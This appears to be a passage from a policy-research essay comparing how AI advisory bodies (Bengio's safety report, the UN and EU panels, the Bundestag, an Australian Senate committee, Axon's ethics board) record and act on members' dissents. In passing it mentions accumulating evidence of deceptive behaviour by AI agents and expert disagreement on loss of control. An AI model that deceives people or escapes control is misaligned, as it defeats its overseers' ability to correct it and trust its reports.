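An older and more general EU rule would give Ruiz much of what she wants. The European Commission's 2016 decision *establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (C(2016) 3301) directs expert groups to work by consensus where they can and otherwise to vote by simple majority. Members who vote against a text or abstain have the right to annex a document "summarising the reasons for their position".

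Unlike the British principles, this rule guarantees dissenters space to give their reasons. It also covers abstainers, who may have doubts about a finding without being ready to reject it. But the right depends on a vote, so if Ruiz lets the chair declare a consensus because she doesn't want to make a scene, she has no dissenting vote or abstention to explain in an annex. The rule also doesn't help members like Adler and Novak, who voted for the same conclusion for different reasons.

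It is uncertain whether the decision applies to the EU's scientific panel. The decision covers groups that the Commission sets up to advise it, and also "other similar entities" that EU lawmakers create and the Commission administers. The panel seems to fit, since it advises a Commission office on implementing a law and the Commission provides its secretariat. The 2025 regulation contains no rule on annexes that would conflict with the decision's rule.

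However, the 2016 decision may not apply to the panel. The 2025 regulation doesn't cite it, and the panel differs from an expert group in some respects. For instance, its members can be paid for their tasks, which expert groups allow only in exceptional cases. Even if the decision applies, the annex right covers "opinions, recommendations or reports", and a qualified alert isn't obviously any of these. Ruiz would have a fair case for an annex to an ordinary opinion and a weaker one for an annex to an alert. A sentence in the panel's rules of procedure would settle the matter.

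The European AI Board's rules of procedure leave out the right to annex a dissent, even though they cite the standard rules attached to the 2016 decision (European Artificial Intelligence Board, 2024). The Board consists of representatives of the EU's member states, who coordinate how the AI Act is applied. Its clause on minutes repeats the decision's wording almost exactly, and its voting clause also calls for consensus first and then a simple majority, but omits the sentence about annexes. Members can make statements before a vote, and the Board must take these into account when it finalises the text. After that, an objector depends on the published minutes including the objection and on the AI Office not redacting it.

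The Board can also decide in writing, with a deadline as short as five working days, and then silence counts as agreement. If 13 of the 27 member states object to a text, 4 approve it and 10 don't reply, the text passes by 14 to 13. The objectors can't force a meeting, because that takes a majority too. Readers would learn most from a printed dissent in this case, because the adopted text looks the same as one that nearly every government wanted.

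### Who holds the right in the IPCC model

The United Nations University (2025) notes that people often compare the UN's AI panel to the IPCC. The IPCC's rule on differing views makes scientific objections easier to find than most AI panels' rules do, because the objections go into the scientific document rather than into minutes, as with the European AI Board.

The IPCC's members are governments, and the right to have a differing view recorded when the panel approves a report belongs to them. An author who loses an argument over a chapter has to rely on colleagues to describe the dispute fairly. Bengio's report and the Oxford proposal also give the right to government nominees or governments themselves. The UN and EU panels consist of independent experts, but neither panel has a published rule that expressly entitles them to have a dissent recorded. Scientists who belong to no delegation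 have their clearest right to a recorded dissent under the Commission's 2016 decision, which wasn't written for AI and may not apply to the EU's AI panel.

The reasons for this are probably practical. A government that feels ignored can withdraw its money or support, and a footnote is an easy way to keep it involved. A disappointed author can do much less harm. But a rule designed to keep governments involved will tend to preserve diplomatic objections, such as a complaint about tone, better than technical ones.

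The IPCC model could change, as a review of the panel's principles and procedures was on the agenda of its March 2026 session in Bangkok. The IPCC (2026) says earlier amendments followed an outside review, which the panel requested after the press scrutinised errors in its fourth assessment.

The table compares the rules. None of them obliges the majority to answer a dissent, or to mention it in the summary.

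| Body | Who decides | Threshold | Right to print a dissent | Placement | Naming | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's report | Chair | None, but the chair seeks consensus first | Yes, for members of the nominated advisory panel | Footnote or appendix | Not stated | None |
| UN panel | The 40 experts | Not published | None published | Not stated | Not stated | None published |
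| Oxford proposal for the UN (not adopted) | Council of 40 states, voting on the experts' draft | Two thirds | Yes, for any state on the council, and for industry and civil society councils if unanimous | Footnote | Not stated | None |
| EU scientific panel | The 60 experts | Majority of members for an alert; other votes left to the panel's own rules | None express; the 2016 decision may supply one | Not stated | Not stated | None |
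| European AI Board | Member states' representatives | Consensus, otherwise a simple majority | None express | Minutes at most | Not stated | None, but the Board must consider statements made before a vote |
| Commission expert groups | Group members | Consensus, otherwise a simple majority | Yes, for members who voted against or abstained | Annex | Not stated | None |
| IPCC | Member governments | Consensus, with differing views explained if it fails | Yes, on request | Scientific document, or meeting report for policy and procedure | Not stated | None |

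## Recorded dissents in the international scientific assessments of AI

Members of Bengio's advisory panel have used their right to a printed objection at least once. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report published in May 2024, has a page headed "Differing views" near the end, between a note from the chair and the glossary. Both entries on it are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, who was then deputy director general of Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder.

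### Ireland's two objections

Seoighe objected that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak "no matter what steps are taken", which might weaken its effect on policymakers.

In the other entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and that they cover regulation as well as technical solutions. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments, which examine how an AI system could affect people's rights before anyone builds or releases it. He called the absence of these assessments a "significant omission".

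This doesn't look like strategic dissent. Before the report came out, Seoighe promoted it in Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, promising policymakers "broad" guidance. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview about the next edition, he described himself as a conduit for Irish AI experts and named three university researchers. The entries may therefore combine the views of several people, though readers couldn't tell that from the entries themselves.

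Neither entry disputes a scientific finding. The executive summary had already ruled out a full assessment of societal impacts and any discussion of policy, so Seoighe was objecting to a choice about what to cover. Such choices matter because officials are likely to worry most about the risks they read about. But the page does not identify which of the report's claims about AI might be wrong.

### The 2024 page and the five checks

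Of the 32 nominees who could have filed an objection, one did. The other 31 probably didn't agree with everything, because the report's 75 contributors wrote in the executive summary that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and how to reduce the danger. Of these disagreements, only Seoighe's point about human rights assessments was recorded as an objection. Some of the others probably belonged to the writers and senior advisers, who couldn't file objections. Some nominees may have felt that the text already described their side fairly, or that an objection wasn't worth the trouble.

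The printed entries total fewer than 150 words. They include Seoighe's name and country, which the rules hadn't guaranteed. Phrases such as "Noted concern that" and "Requested that" read like the minutes of a meeting, so someone may have shortened a longer comment. The complaint about tone gives no example sentences, so a writer who wanted to fix the problem would have had to guess where it was.

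The executive summary mentions neither Seoighe nor the dissent on page 86. A reader who stopped there would learn that the experts disagreed, but not that one of them thought the whole report too gloomy. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* doesn't mention Seoighe's objections either, although disagreement was its subject. It covers the disputes in the field over mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control, all of which the majority text describes. One article can't represent all the coverage, but a journalist looking for disagreement had more reason than most to turn to page 86. Specialists did find the dissent, since Pouget and colleagues quoted its complaint about tone.

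The report contains no direct reply to Seoighe. In the note just before the dissent, the chair called a balanced discussion of AI "especially important", which may or may not be an indirect answer to the charge of negativity. The note's list of improvements for the next edition includes more on the environment and on the "AI Divide" (the unequal access to AI's benefits around the world), but not human rights or tone.

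The report summarized the objection at the back and did not reply to it, so it seems so far to have set the objection aside. It is harder to tell whether later editions acted on it.

### Changes in the 2025 and 2026 reports

The UK government published the first full report in January 2025, and its tone is somewhat milder than that of the 2024 version. A heading in the 2024 executive summary warned that general-purpose AI "can pose severe risks to individual and public safety and wellbeing". The corresponding 2025 heading describes several harms as well established and evidence of others as "gradually emerging". The 2024 conclusion invoked the precautionary principle, the idea that serious risks can justify action before the evidence is complete. The 2025 conclusion drops the principle but still calls for urgent international agreement. The 2025 report also includes a new remark that AI helps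 people and organisations in most of its uses.

One addition is very close to Seoighe's complaint. Under the heading "AI does not happen to us", the writers acknowledge that uncertainty about the future "can evoke fatalism", but say that societies and governments will decide which path AI takes. The 2024 report had already stated that nothing about AI's future was inevitable, so this was a change of emphasis.

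The dissent may not account for all of these changes, since other people were also asking for changes. In 2024 the chair kept companies from commenting on the drafts to avoid conflicts of interest. For the 2025 edition, 14 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and 19 civil society organisations reviewed the text. AI companies have an interest in a less alarming report. The writers also had more time, and may have found the earlier wording too strong on returning to it.

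On human rights, the clearest changes are in the chapter on risk management. A table of methods includes the fundamental rights impact assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for some high-risk systems. The writers also call human rights impact assessments "highly relevant for AI systems of all kinds". They argue that scientists can't manage AI's risks alone and that affected communities should take part, which fits Seoighe's request for a less purely technical perspective. But the AI Act became law in the summer of 2024, between the two reports, so the writers had a reason to add its assessments regardless of any complaint. The report still doesn't attempt a full assessment of societal impacts or recommend policies.

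The best evidence that Ireland influenced the text comes from Seoighe, who told Silicon Republic that Ireland had flagged objections about human rights in earlier drafts and that "in fairness" the British team had dealt with them in later versions. He was in a good position to know, since he had seen both the comments and the results. However, he was talking about comments on drafts, which any nominee could make, and the article doesn't mention the printed page. The comments alone might have been enough to change the text. To separate the effect of the comments from that of the printed page, researchers would need the panel's comments on each draft and the writers' responses. The IPCC publishes such records for its own reports.

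Susan Leavy, an AI ethicist at University College Dublin and one of the three researchers Seoighe named, was not a contributor in 2024 but was a senior adviser in 2025 and 2026. Ireland therefore also gained someone closer to the writing, who may achieve more by influencing the drafts than an objector can by recording a dissent at the end of the report. Her appointment may have had nothing to do with the dissent, as the number of contributors grew from 75 to 96 in 2025.

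By January 2025 Seoighe, who had been the only named supporter of the complaint about tone, was defending the report's focus on risk. He said the report was meant to examine what could go wrong. The changes may have satisfied him, or he may have come to agree with the chair about the report's purpose.

The gain on human rights was partly temporary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the next edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments, such as the UN panel's. According to a footnote, the 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The new edition still covers some societal impacts, with sections on human autonomy and on making society more resilient to harm from AI. But its explanation of the narrower scope doesn't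 mention that a member of the report's own panel had complained about a similar gap two years earlier. Unless someone raises a dissent again, a later edition can undo its effect without anyone arguing against it.

Much of what Seoighe asked for appeared instead in the UN panel's preliminary report, which has sections on education, democracy and human rights. The report recommends human rights impact assessments as an established way to identify and reduce risks. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he could have brought the request to it. A simpler explanation is that human rights are central to the UN's work, so a UN panel would probably have covered them anyway.

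### Disagreement without named dissenters

The 2025 and 2026 reports no longer include a separate section of differing views. Neither contents page lists one, and in the 2025 report a list of acronyms directly follows the conclusion. The rules also allow objections in footnotes, which a contents page wouldn't show.

It's unclear why the later reports record no dissents. Every nominee may have been content with the text, the secretariat may have stopped offering the option to dissent, or members with doubts may have decided that the 2024 page had achieved too little. The 2024 page opened with a statement that panel members had been offered the option. A similar statement in the later reports, adding that nobody had used it, would have removed most of the ambiguity.

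Reported disagreement partly made up for the loss. In the 2024 executive summary, Bengio and the other contributors wrote that experts disagreed about how plausible it was that society would lose control of AI, and about when this might happen. The 2025 summary is more precise: some experts consider it implausible within the next several years, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the consequences would be so severe. These three positions are more useful to an official than a statement that experts disagree, although "some" could mean two people or half the field. The 2026 executive summary no longer sets out the split in its passage on loss of control.

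The general admission that contributors disagree has also become weaker, as the table shows.

| Report | Recorded dissent | Statement about the contributors' agreement | Disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, May 2024 | Two entries by one nominee | They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | Does not represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor |
| UK government, January 2025 | No section for it | The same words | The same |
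| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | No section for it | They "differ on some points" | Does not necessarily represent those views |
| United Nations, July 2026 | None | "Broad, but not unilateral, agreement" | No member need endorse every point |

The 2025 report repeats the 2024 sentence almost unchanged, although it has 21 more contributors and a new text. This suggests that the sentence is a standard formula and that nobody asked the experts again what they still disagreed about.

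The disclaimers are even less informative. According to them, the 2024 and 2025 reports did not represent anyone's views, including those of the chair, who had "ultimate responsibility" for the report. The short update of October 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), has the same notice. Bengio and colleagues added the word "necessarily" in 2026, which is an improvement because it leaves open whether the chair agrees with the report.

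There are good reasons for a disclaimer. The 2024 panel included an official from the US Department of Commerce and a researcher from Sony, whose employers might not have let them take part if readers could mistake the text for government or company policy. Also, no one is likely to agree with every sentence of a long report, and printing every objection would be impractical.

A disclaimer applies equally to everyone, so if Adler drafted the sentence about testing and Ruiz thinks it's dangerously wrong, readers can't learn that from the disclaimer. A signed dissent is informative because most members don't file one, so it singles out a person and a claim.

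A report can have both a disclaimer and recorded dissents, as the 2024 report did, but a disclaimer may make dissents less likely. If readers already know that the report doesn't represent Ruiz's views, she has less reason to annoy her colleagues by explaining her disagreement. The members of Bengio's panel also became less visible in the 2026 report, which lists only the countries and organisations that nominated them. Their names are on a separate web page. The United States, which declined to back the report, isn't among the countries listed.

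### The UN panel's report

The preliminary report from the United Nations records no dissent. The panel's 40 members had only three months to write it, but the short deadline alone does not seem to explain the absence. The interim report of 2024 was also written quickly, within six months, and it included a page of differing views that took fewer than 150 words.

Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras has served on both panels. As India's nominee in 2024, he could have had an objection printed in the report, although the chair controlled it. He is one of the authors on the UN panel, but no published rule entitles him to have a dissent printed.

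The UN panel does report some disagreement in the field, and its treatment of economics is quite good. In one forecast, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, while in others it raises total output by 5% to 7% over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. To explain the disagreement, the panel cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters. The respondents differed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, even when they assumed the same rate of technical progress. A finance minister can learn from this what to watch, and might not have learned it from a short dissent by one economist on the panel.

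The report is less consistent about elections. In a box about deepfakes, the panel notes that some experts attribute recent incidents to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this, without giving either side's reasons. Fifteen pages earlier, in the chapter that summarises the evidence, the panel refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced by AI-generated deepfakes" and mentions no dispute, so anyone who read only that chapter would think the matter was settled.

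The UN panel warns that the risk of losing control of AI systems "grows significantly" as they gain more freedom to act. Unlike Bengio's 2025 report, it doesn't describe a range of expert opinion on how likely this outcome is, and it doesn't list the subject among its evidence gaps. Opinion may well have shifted between the two reports, because AI agents had become much more capable and evidence of deceptive behaviour had accumulated, but the panel doesn't claim that the sceptics have changed their minds. The report doesn't indicate whether any of the panel's 40 members still think the scenario implausible.

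In a related criticism in Tech Policy Press, the Umeå researchers argued that the report emphasises frontier AI and catastrophic risk at the expense of the harms that existing systems cause, and that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. The first claim is debatable, since at least four of the report's seven domain chapters deal largely with present uses and harms. The second is hard to test because the panel hasn't explained how it chose and ranked its topics. A dissent from a member with different interests would be some evidence that the emphasis reflects who sits on the panel, while a statement that every member had been free to object and none had would be evidence against it.

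The critics also pointed out that the panel has published no declarations of interest for individual members. It names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. Dang's reason for wanting signed dissents also applies to a majority, and readers of this panel's work do not know the members' interests or which members support which findings.

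Under the disclaimer, no member "is expected to endorse every single point". This is compatible with all 40 members agreeing on everything, or with each rejecting a different chapter. The critics overstated this by quoting the disclaimer as admitting that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members reject something in the report.

The two co-chairs have had more chance to speak for themselves. A United Nations press release (2026) quoted Bengio as warning that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, called the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" too high. The UN also posted a "personal message" from the two on the same web page as the report. The other 38 members got no such platform, although the UN offered panel members for interviews and expected more than 30 of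 them at a meeting of governments in Geneva that month. A member who disagreed with the report could have told a journalist there, but the objection would have appeared in a news story, where officials who later consulted the report wouldn't have found it.

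## Dissents, resignations and rival reports in other AI panels

Parliaments have published far more dissent about AI than the scientific panels have. One 2020 report by the German Bundestag's study commission on AI included 71 dissents, and four of the six members of an Australian Senate committee added their own statements to its report in 2024. Politicians sit on both bodies and usually lose little by disagreeing in public, so these reports are a poor guide to how often scientists would dissent. They are more useful for studying how readers and governments respond to published dissents.

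### Seventy-one dissents in 800 pages

The German commission had 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts. They met 94 times in two years, partly in six project groups on subjects such as health, work and the media. Schröder and Röspel (2020), both commission members, count 71 *Sondervoten* (recorded dissents, literally "special votes") in a report of about 800 pages.

They also count six replies to the dissents. The rules of the international AI panels don't oblige a majority to answer dissents, so a dissenter in Berlin had a slightly better chance of getting a reply than most, though still a small one.

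The split probably followed party lines for the most part, because the parliamentary groups nominated the experts as well as the politicians. The German computing association FIfF said that party differences on the Bundestag's earlier internet commission were clearest in the votes and the many Sondervoten. A dissent like this is less informative than one from Ruiz, because anyone who knew the party's programme could have guessed much of it. But an opposition party's dissent also shows what it might do in office. The Greens and the Free Democrats, both in opposition in 2020, joined the federal government a year later.

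The commission's interim summaries showed little of this dissent. The project group on work, education and research published its summary in September 2020, seven weeks before the final report. According to a note on the first page of the Bundestag document, the summary gives the majority's position, and Sondervoten would come only with the final report. Although it left out members' dissents, the summary named an expert who had addressed the group, Sascha Stowasser, and reported his view that existing workplace-safety law was good enough for AI.

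The project group on the economy did better. The Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“ Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2019) records in a footnote that a minority wanted public support only for AI that serves the common good, not for AI as such. The footnote gives no names or reasons, but it was attached to the disputed passage in a short document published ten months before the final report. An official planning a funding programme in early 2020 could have used it.

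A month after the final report came out, Schröder and Röspel published a selection of passages for trade unionists, explaining that the full text was hard to take in. Schröder was a trade unionist, and Röspel was a Social Democrat who had chaired the group on work. They said that one of their criteria for choosing passages was Schröder's personal preferences. Schröder also used traffic-light colours to score the report against 21 demands of the service workers' union ver.di. Fifteen were green, four yellow and two red, the red ones being state-funded part-time training and protection for whistleblowers.

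This was a rival summary rather than a rival report, since Schröder and Röspel left the wording of every passage unchanged. It's an easy remedy for an unread document, and dissenters could use it too. If a project group's own chair thought that readers needed help to find the agreed text, an ordinary Sondervotum probably had little chance of being read.

It is hard to trace any government decision to the dissents. Green members of the Bundestag asked the government what it had done about the commission's early proposals, arguing that such a commission can be effective only if the government takes up its recommendations. The government's reply, *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, dealt with recommendations from the commission's first half, before the final report and its dissents existed. The cabinet updated its national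 AI strategy about five weeks after the final report, which left officials little time to study 71 objections.

A more recent German commission on competition and AI, set up by the Ministry for Economic Affairs, instead adopted its principles and recommendations as a whole. According to a notice at the front of its final report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, 2026), these don't necessarily reflect the opinions of individual members, let alone those of the organisations they represent. Bengio's report and the UN panel use much the same disclaimer.

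### Three statements from a committee of six

The Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) is the work of two senators from the governing Labor Party, two from the opposition Coalition of Liberals and Nationals, one Green, and the independent David Pocock. It makes 13 recommendations, the first for a new economy-wide law on high-risk uses of AI. Only the two Labor senators, one of whom chaired the committee, signed without adding a statement.

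McGrath and Reynolds set out the Coalition's objections in the 93 numbered paragraphs of *Dissenting report*, taking the 13 recommendations one at a time. They reject one outright, support four (one with a condition), and mostly query, sidestep or postpone the rest. They would accept a new AI law only as a "last resort", to fill gaps that amendments to existing laws couldn't close.

The two dissenting committee members take their evidence for this mainly from the majority's report. They cite three organisations that warned against new regulation or wanted the government to look at existing laws first, and all three citations lead to the same page of that report. The majority had therefore already reported this disagreement in its account of the submissions. The dissent adds that two members found the argument convincing, and explains what they would do about it.

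Senators McGrath and Reynolds reject the fifth recommendation, which would include uses that affect "the rights of people at work" in the legal definition of high-risk AI. They object, correctly, that not all uses of AI by people at work are high-risk, but the majority proposed including only those that affect workers' rights. That would cover an employer's system for choosing whom to dismiss, but not a spelling checker. The majority could have cleared this up in a one-paragraph reply, or forced the senators to explain why they thought the definition would cover spelling checkers in practice.

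McGrath and Reynolds quote a government statement from January 2024 that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". They use it to show that the government had been idle, and call the inaction "a disgrace". A reply might also have pointed out that the statement is a reason to want new legislation, which they would rather avoid. The two positions are compatible if amending existing laws would be enough, but McGrath and Reynolds don't say which amendments they have in mind.

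The dissent mixes the senators' technical objections with ordinary party politics. Its closing pages accuse Labor of a "dystopian" vision for the country and complain about its handling of parliamentary questions, which has little to do with AI.

On elections, though, Senators McGrath and Reynolds used their dissents rather well. They attached one to the committee's October 2024 interim report on AI and democracy, mostly reserving their position until after the US election. In November they agreed with the majority that AI seemed not to have had a significant impact on that election, and concluded that AI disinformation was unlikely to be an imminent risk to Australian democracy. They opposed two of the five interim recommendations, agreed with two and accepted the fifth with a request for consultation. A government taskforce later assessed that AI hadn't interfered with the running of Australia's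 own 2025 election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. This gives their view some support, although it doesn't settle whether deepfakes changed any votes.

The other two statements have the milder title "additional comments", which the Senate uses when members broadly accept a report but want to add to it. The Australian Greens, represented by the committee's deputy chair, David Shoebridge, were "a little disappointed" that the majority hadn't proposed an overall national strategy. They thought the focus on high-risk AI had left everyday uses unexamined. They also pointed out, as many witnesses had but the majority hadn't, that companies were interpreting old contracts with performers and writers, some signed before generative AI existed, as permission to train models on their work or copy their voices.

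Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, backed all the chair's recommendations but wanted some to go "further, faster". He asked for a law on high-risk AI in the next sitting period, a ban on AI in election material, stronger copyright law and a national AI safety centre. His case for the centre relied on Greg Sadler, head of the charity Good Ancestors, who had told the committee that Australia's existing National AI Centre promoted adoption and couldn't easily put safety first.

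Additional comments would also suit members like Adler and Novak, who could use them to explain their different reasons for the same conclusion. The Coalition asks for less law and Pocock asks for more, so the three statements make the majority look moderate whatever the merits of its recommendations, an effect none of their writers is likely to have wanted.

### What the Australian government did

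The press mentioned the statements on the first day, but only briefly. In its opening sentence, Cyber Daily's *Select committee on adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024) lists the dissenting senators and the additional comments among the contents of the 222-page report, then summarizes the report by the majority's 13 recommendations.

The government took 16 months to respond. Its response (Australian Government, 2026) is organised by theme, and each theme begins with a list of the recommendations it addresses. The lists include all eight from the Greens and Pocock, but the government didn't state which of them it accepted.

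| Proposal | Who wanted it | Government's position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New law for high-risk AI | The majority; Pocock wanted it sooner, the Coalition only as a last resort | Existing laws "remain the foundation" |
| National AI safety centre | Pocock | An AI Safety Institute, with A$29.8 million over four years |
| Ban on AI in election material | Pocock | No ban; further changes wait for a parliamentary inquiry |
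| National AI strategy | Greens | A National AI Plan, published in December 2025 |
| Guidance on unfair contracts in creative industries | Greens | No measure on contracts |
| Fully automated decisions only where they leave people better off | Greens | A legal framework in preparation, with no mention of this test |
| Roadmap for the environmental impact of AI | Greens | Voluntary principles for data centres, in preparation |

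The safety institute is the clearest success for a view outside the majority text, because the 13 recommendations did not include one. Pocock may not deserve much of the credit, since Britain already had such an institute and Sadler had directly urged the committee to copy it.

The government listed the guidance on contracts under two themes, workers and copyright, without discussing the problem the Greens described under either one. Listing a recommendation can therefore mean little, but someone counting recommendations "addressed" would score this one as a success.

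The Coalition got the least acknowledgement. The government said the Coalition had commented on the 13 final recommendations and the fifth interim one, and had offered no alternatives that needed a response. This overlooks the Coalition's comments on the other four interim recommendations, two of which it had opposed. Part of the trouble was that the government's response is organised around numbered recommendations, and the Coalition had written only objections. A dissenter who wants a reply from a government that responds this way would do well to write the objection as a recommendation.

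Yet on the biggest question, the Labor government ended up closer to the Coalition's dissent than to the report of the committee its own senator had chaired. It is relying on existing laws, much as McGrath and Reynolds had wanted, and the new institute won't be a regulator. The dissent probably wasn't the reason, since industry groups had made the same case to the committee, and in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's own advisory body on economic reform, urged the government to pause its plans for mandatory rules. As with Justice Miller's dissent on paper money, a dissenter's position can prevail without anyone mentioning the dissent.

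### How the EU's "red lines" disappeared

Dissenters on other AI panels voiced their objections outside the panel. The best-known case is the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, whose 52 members published ethics guidelines in April 2019. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* under the title "Ethics washing made in Europe".

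Metzinger and the machine-learning researcher Urs Bergmann were assigned to draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By Metzinger's account, the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, first asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Members from industry, along with others who wanted a more positive document, then insisted on dropping the term "red lines". The published guidelines discuss weapons and citizen scoring as examples of "critical concerns".

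This is one participant's version, and the members who wanted the change might describe it differently. But it shows how an objection was weakened step by step, which a panel's record usually leaves out. Readers of the guidelines could tell that the group was concerned about autonomous weapons, but not that some members had wanted to rule them out.

On paper, Metzinger had a formal way to dissent. The group was a Commission expert group, so the right to annex a dissent under the Commission's 2016 decision should have applied if the members held a vote. The guidelines instead include a disclaimer that the members support the overall framework but don't necessarily agree with every statement. Metzinger's own view was similar. He wasn't proud of the compromise, but he thought it was the best document of its kind in the world.

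An annex would have given later officials the original wording of the deleted red lines beside the text that replaced them. Metzinger's essay probably reached many more people than an annex would have, and it helped make "ethics washing" a common term for ethical promises that serve mainly to hold off regulation. The EU's AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring, though it doesn't cover military uses of AI. Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament had also campaigned for bans, so nobody can say how much Metzinger contributed to the Act's restrictions.

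### A shadow report in New York

New York City set up a task force in 2018 to recommend how the city should oversee automated decision systems, the software that agencies use to help make decisions, such as which school a child attends. The local law that created the task force did not give members the right to attach a dissent. The task force's main difficulty was that the city never gave it a full list of the systems in use, so its members had to make recommendations about software they couldn't examine.

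The official report came out in November 2019. About two weeks later the AI Now Institute, a research group then based at New York University, published *Confronting Black Boxes*, which it called a shadow report. Meredith Whittaker, one of AI Now's founders, had served on the task force. The shadow report describes how the process went wrong and makes its own recommendations to New York and to other cities that might try something similar.

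A dissent annex would have been a poor fit for the objection in New York, because an annex is for disputing a panel's findings and the complaint was that the panel lacked the information to make any. The shadow report also took a good deal of work by people with salaries and research assistants, which a lone member wouldn't have had. The drawback of a shadow report is that an official who reads the city's report has no reason to know that the shadow report exists.

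The mayor created a new post to oversee algorithms on the day the official report came out, too early for the shadow report to have had any effect. A 2022 city law requires agencies to report each year which algorithmic tools they use, which partly provides the missing list. The shadow report may have helped bring about that law, but so may embarrassment over the task force's failure, which members had complained about in public before either report appeared.

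### The vote on Axon's drones

Axon, an American company, makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed not to do so for the time being.

In 2022 Axon asked its AI ethics board about a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. The board voted eight to four against it and began preparing a public report on its reasons. In late May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected. Nine members resigned within days, and Axon paused the project.

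The objectors were the majority here, so a minority report would have been no use to them. They disagreed with the company, and the board could only advise it. The board did have a channel for its reasons, the public report, but the chief executive's announcement came first. (Meta's Oversight Board, a better-known company body, works more like a court and describes minority views in its decisions.)

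The members who resigned objected to a far larger plan than the trial the panel had voted on, and they had asked the company not to announce it. They were willing to be overruled on the small trial and had worked on safeguards in case the company went ahead. Nine people resigned but only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who left had not opposed it.

The Axon resignations had the fastest result of the departures described here. A company sets up an ethics board partly to improve its reputation, and the board does much less for that reputation if most of its members have just quit in public. The members of the EU's expert group could not make a comparable threat because the guidelines were already finished. But the Axon members could use their threat only once, and after they left they had no vote on whether the pause would become permanent.

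### The United States as a dissenter

Governments can leave too, as the United States did when it gave feedback on the 2026 edition of Bengio's report but declined to back it. The British principles for the first edition would have allowed an American nominee to have a differing view noted in the report, as Ireland's nominee did in 2024. By declining, the US government gave up the chance to show every reader a specific objection.

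The United States may have preferred declining to back the report over dissenting in a footnote. A footnote has to make a specific objection, which other experts can check, while a government that declines to back a report doesn't have to say which finding is wrong. The writers also had the American comments and could have changed passages in response, so the United States may have had some of a participant's influence without any of the responsibility.

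The United States objected more openly to the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel hadn't written anything yet, so the United States was opposing its existence rather than any of its findings. Officials who read the panel's report on, say, deepfakes can't tell from the vote whether American experts dispute the evidence.

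Both episodes are closer to diplomacy than to scientific disagreement. Neither is evidence that American scientists reject the findings, though a reader could easily take it that way. The episodes still affect how others read the reports, because the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has not joined one and voted against the other.

### Printing and leaving on the five checks

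The members in all these cases objected openly, so they pass the first check. The table compares the cases on the others.

| Case | Channel inside the panel | Printed in the report? | Carried further? | Answered? | Acted on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundestag commission | Sondervoten | Yes, 71 | One interim summary has an unsigned minority footnote | Six replies | No clear case |
| Australian Senate committee | Dissenting reports and additional comments | Yes, three statements | Mentioned in the press, without the arguments | The government listed eight proposals but argued with none | Safety institute created; no new AI law so far |
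| EU expert group | An annex, but only after a vote | No | Yes, through Metzinger's essay | Not in the guidelines | Some social scoring banned later |
| New York task force | None in the law | No | Yes, through AI Now's shadow report | Not in the city's report | Annual reporting law in 2022 |
| Axon's ethics board | A vote and a planned public report | No, the members resigned first | Yes, widely | Yes, by the company | Project paused within days |
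| United States and Bengio's report | A noted view, for countries with a nominee | No | Yes, in news stories | No | Nothing visible |

A resignation is much more likely than a printed dissent to get into the newspapers, because it is an event. It also tends to leave the objection in the member's own words, since no secretariat shortens it. Printed dissents serve later readers better, because the objection is in the same document as the finding. Someone reading the EU guidelines today would have to know Metzinger's name to find out about the red lines.

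A member who stays on a panel can also return to the subject later. McGrath and Reynolds reserved their position in October, waited for an overseas election, and filed again in November with more evidence. Pocock could remind the government that it hadn't acted on the committee's interim recommendations. The former members of Axon's board could comment on the company's next plan only as outsiders, without any confidential information it would have shown them as members.

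On the last two checks, the difference seems to depend less on the form of the objection than on whether the recipient needed the objector. Axon needed its board's good name and gave way within days, while the Australian government misdescribed the dissent of the Coalition, whose agreement it didn't need. A chair who is about to ask the same experts for another report might give their printed objection more attention than either government did here.

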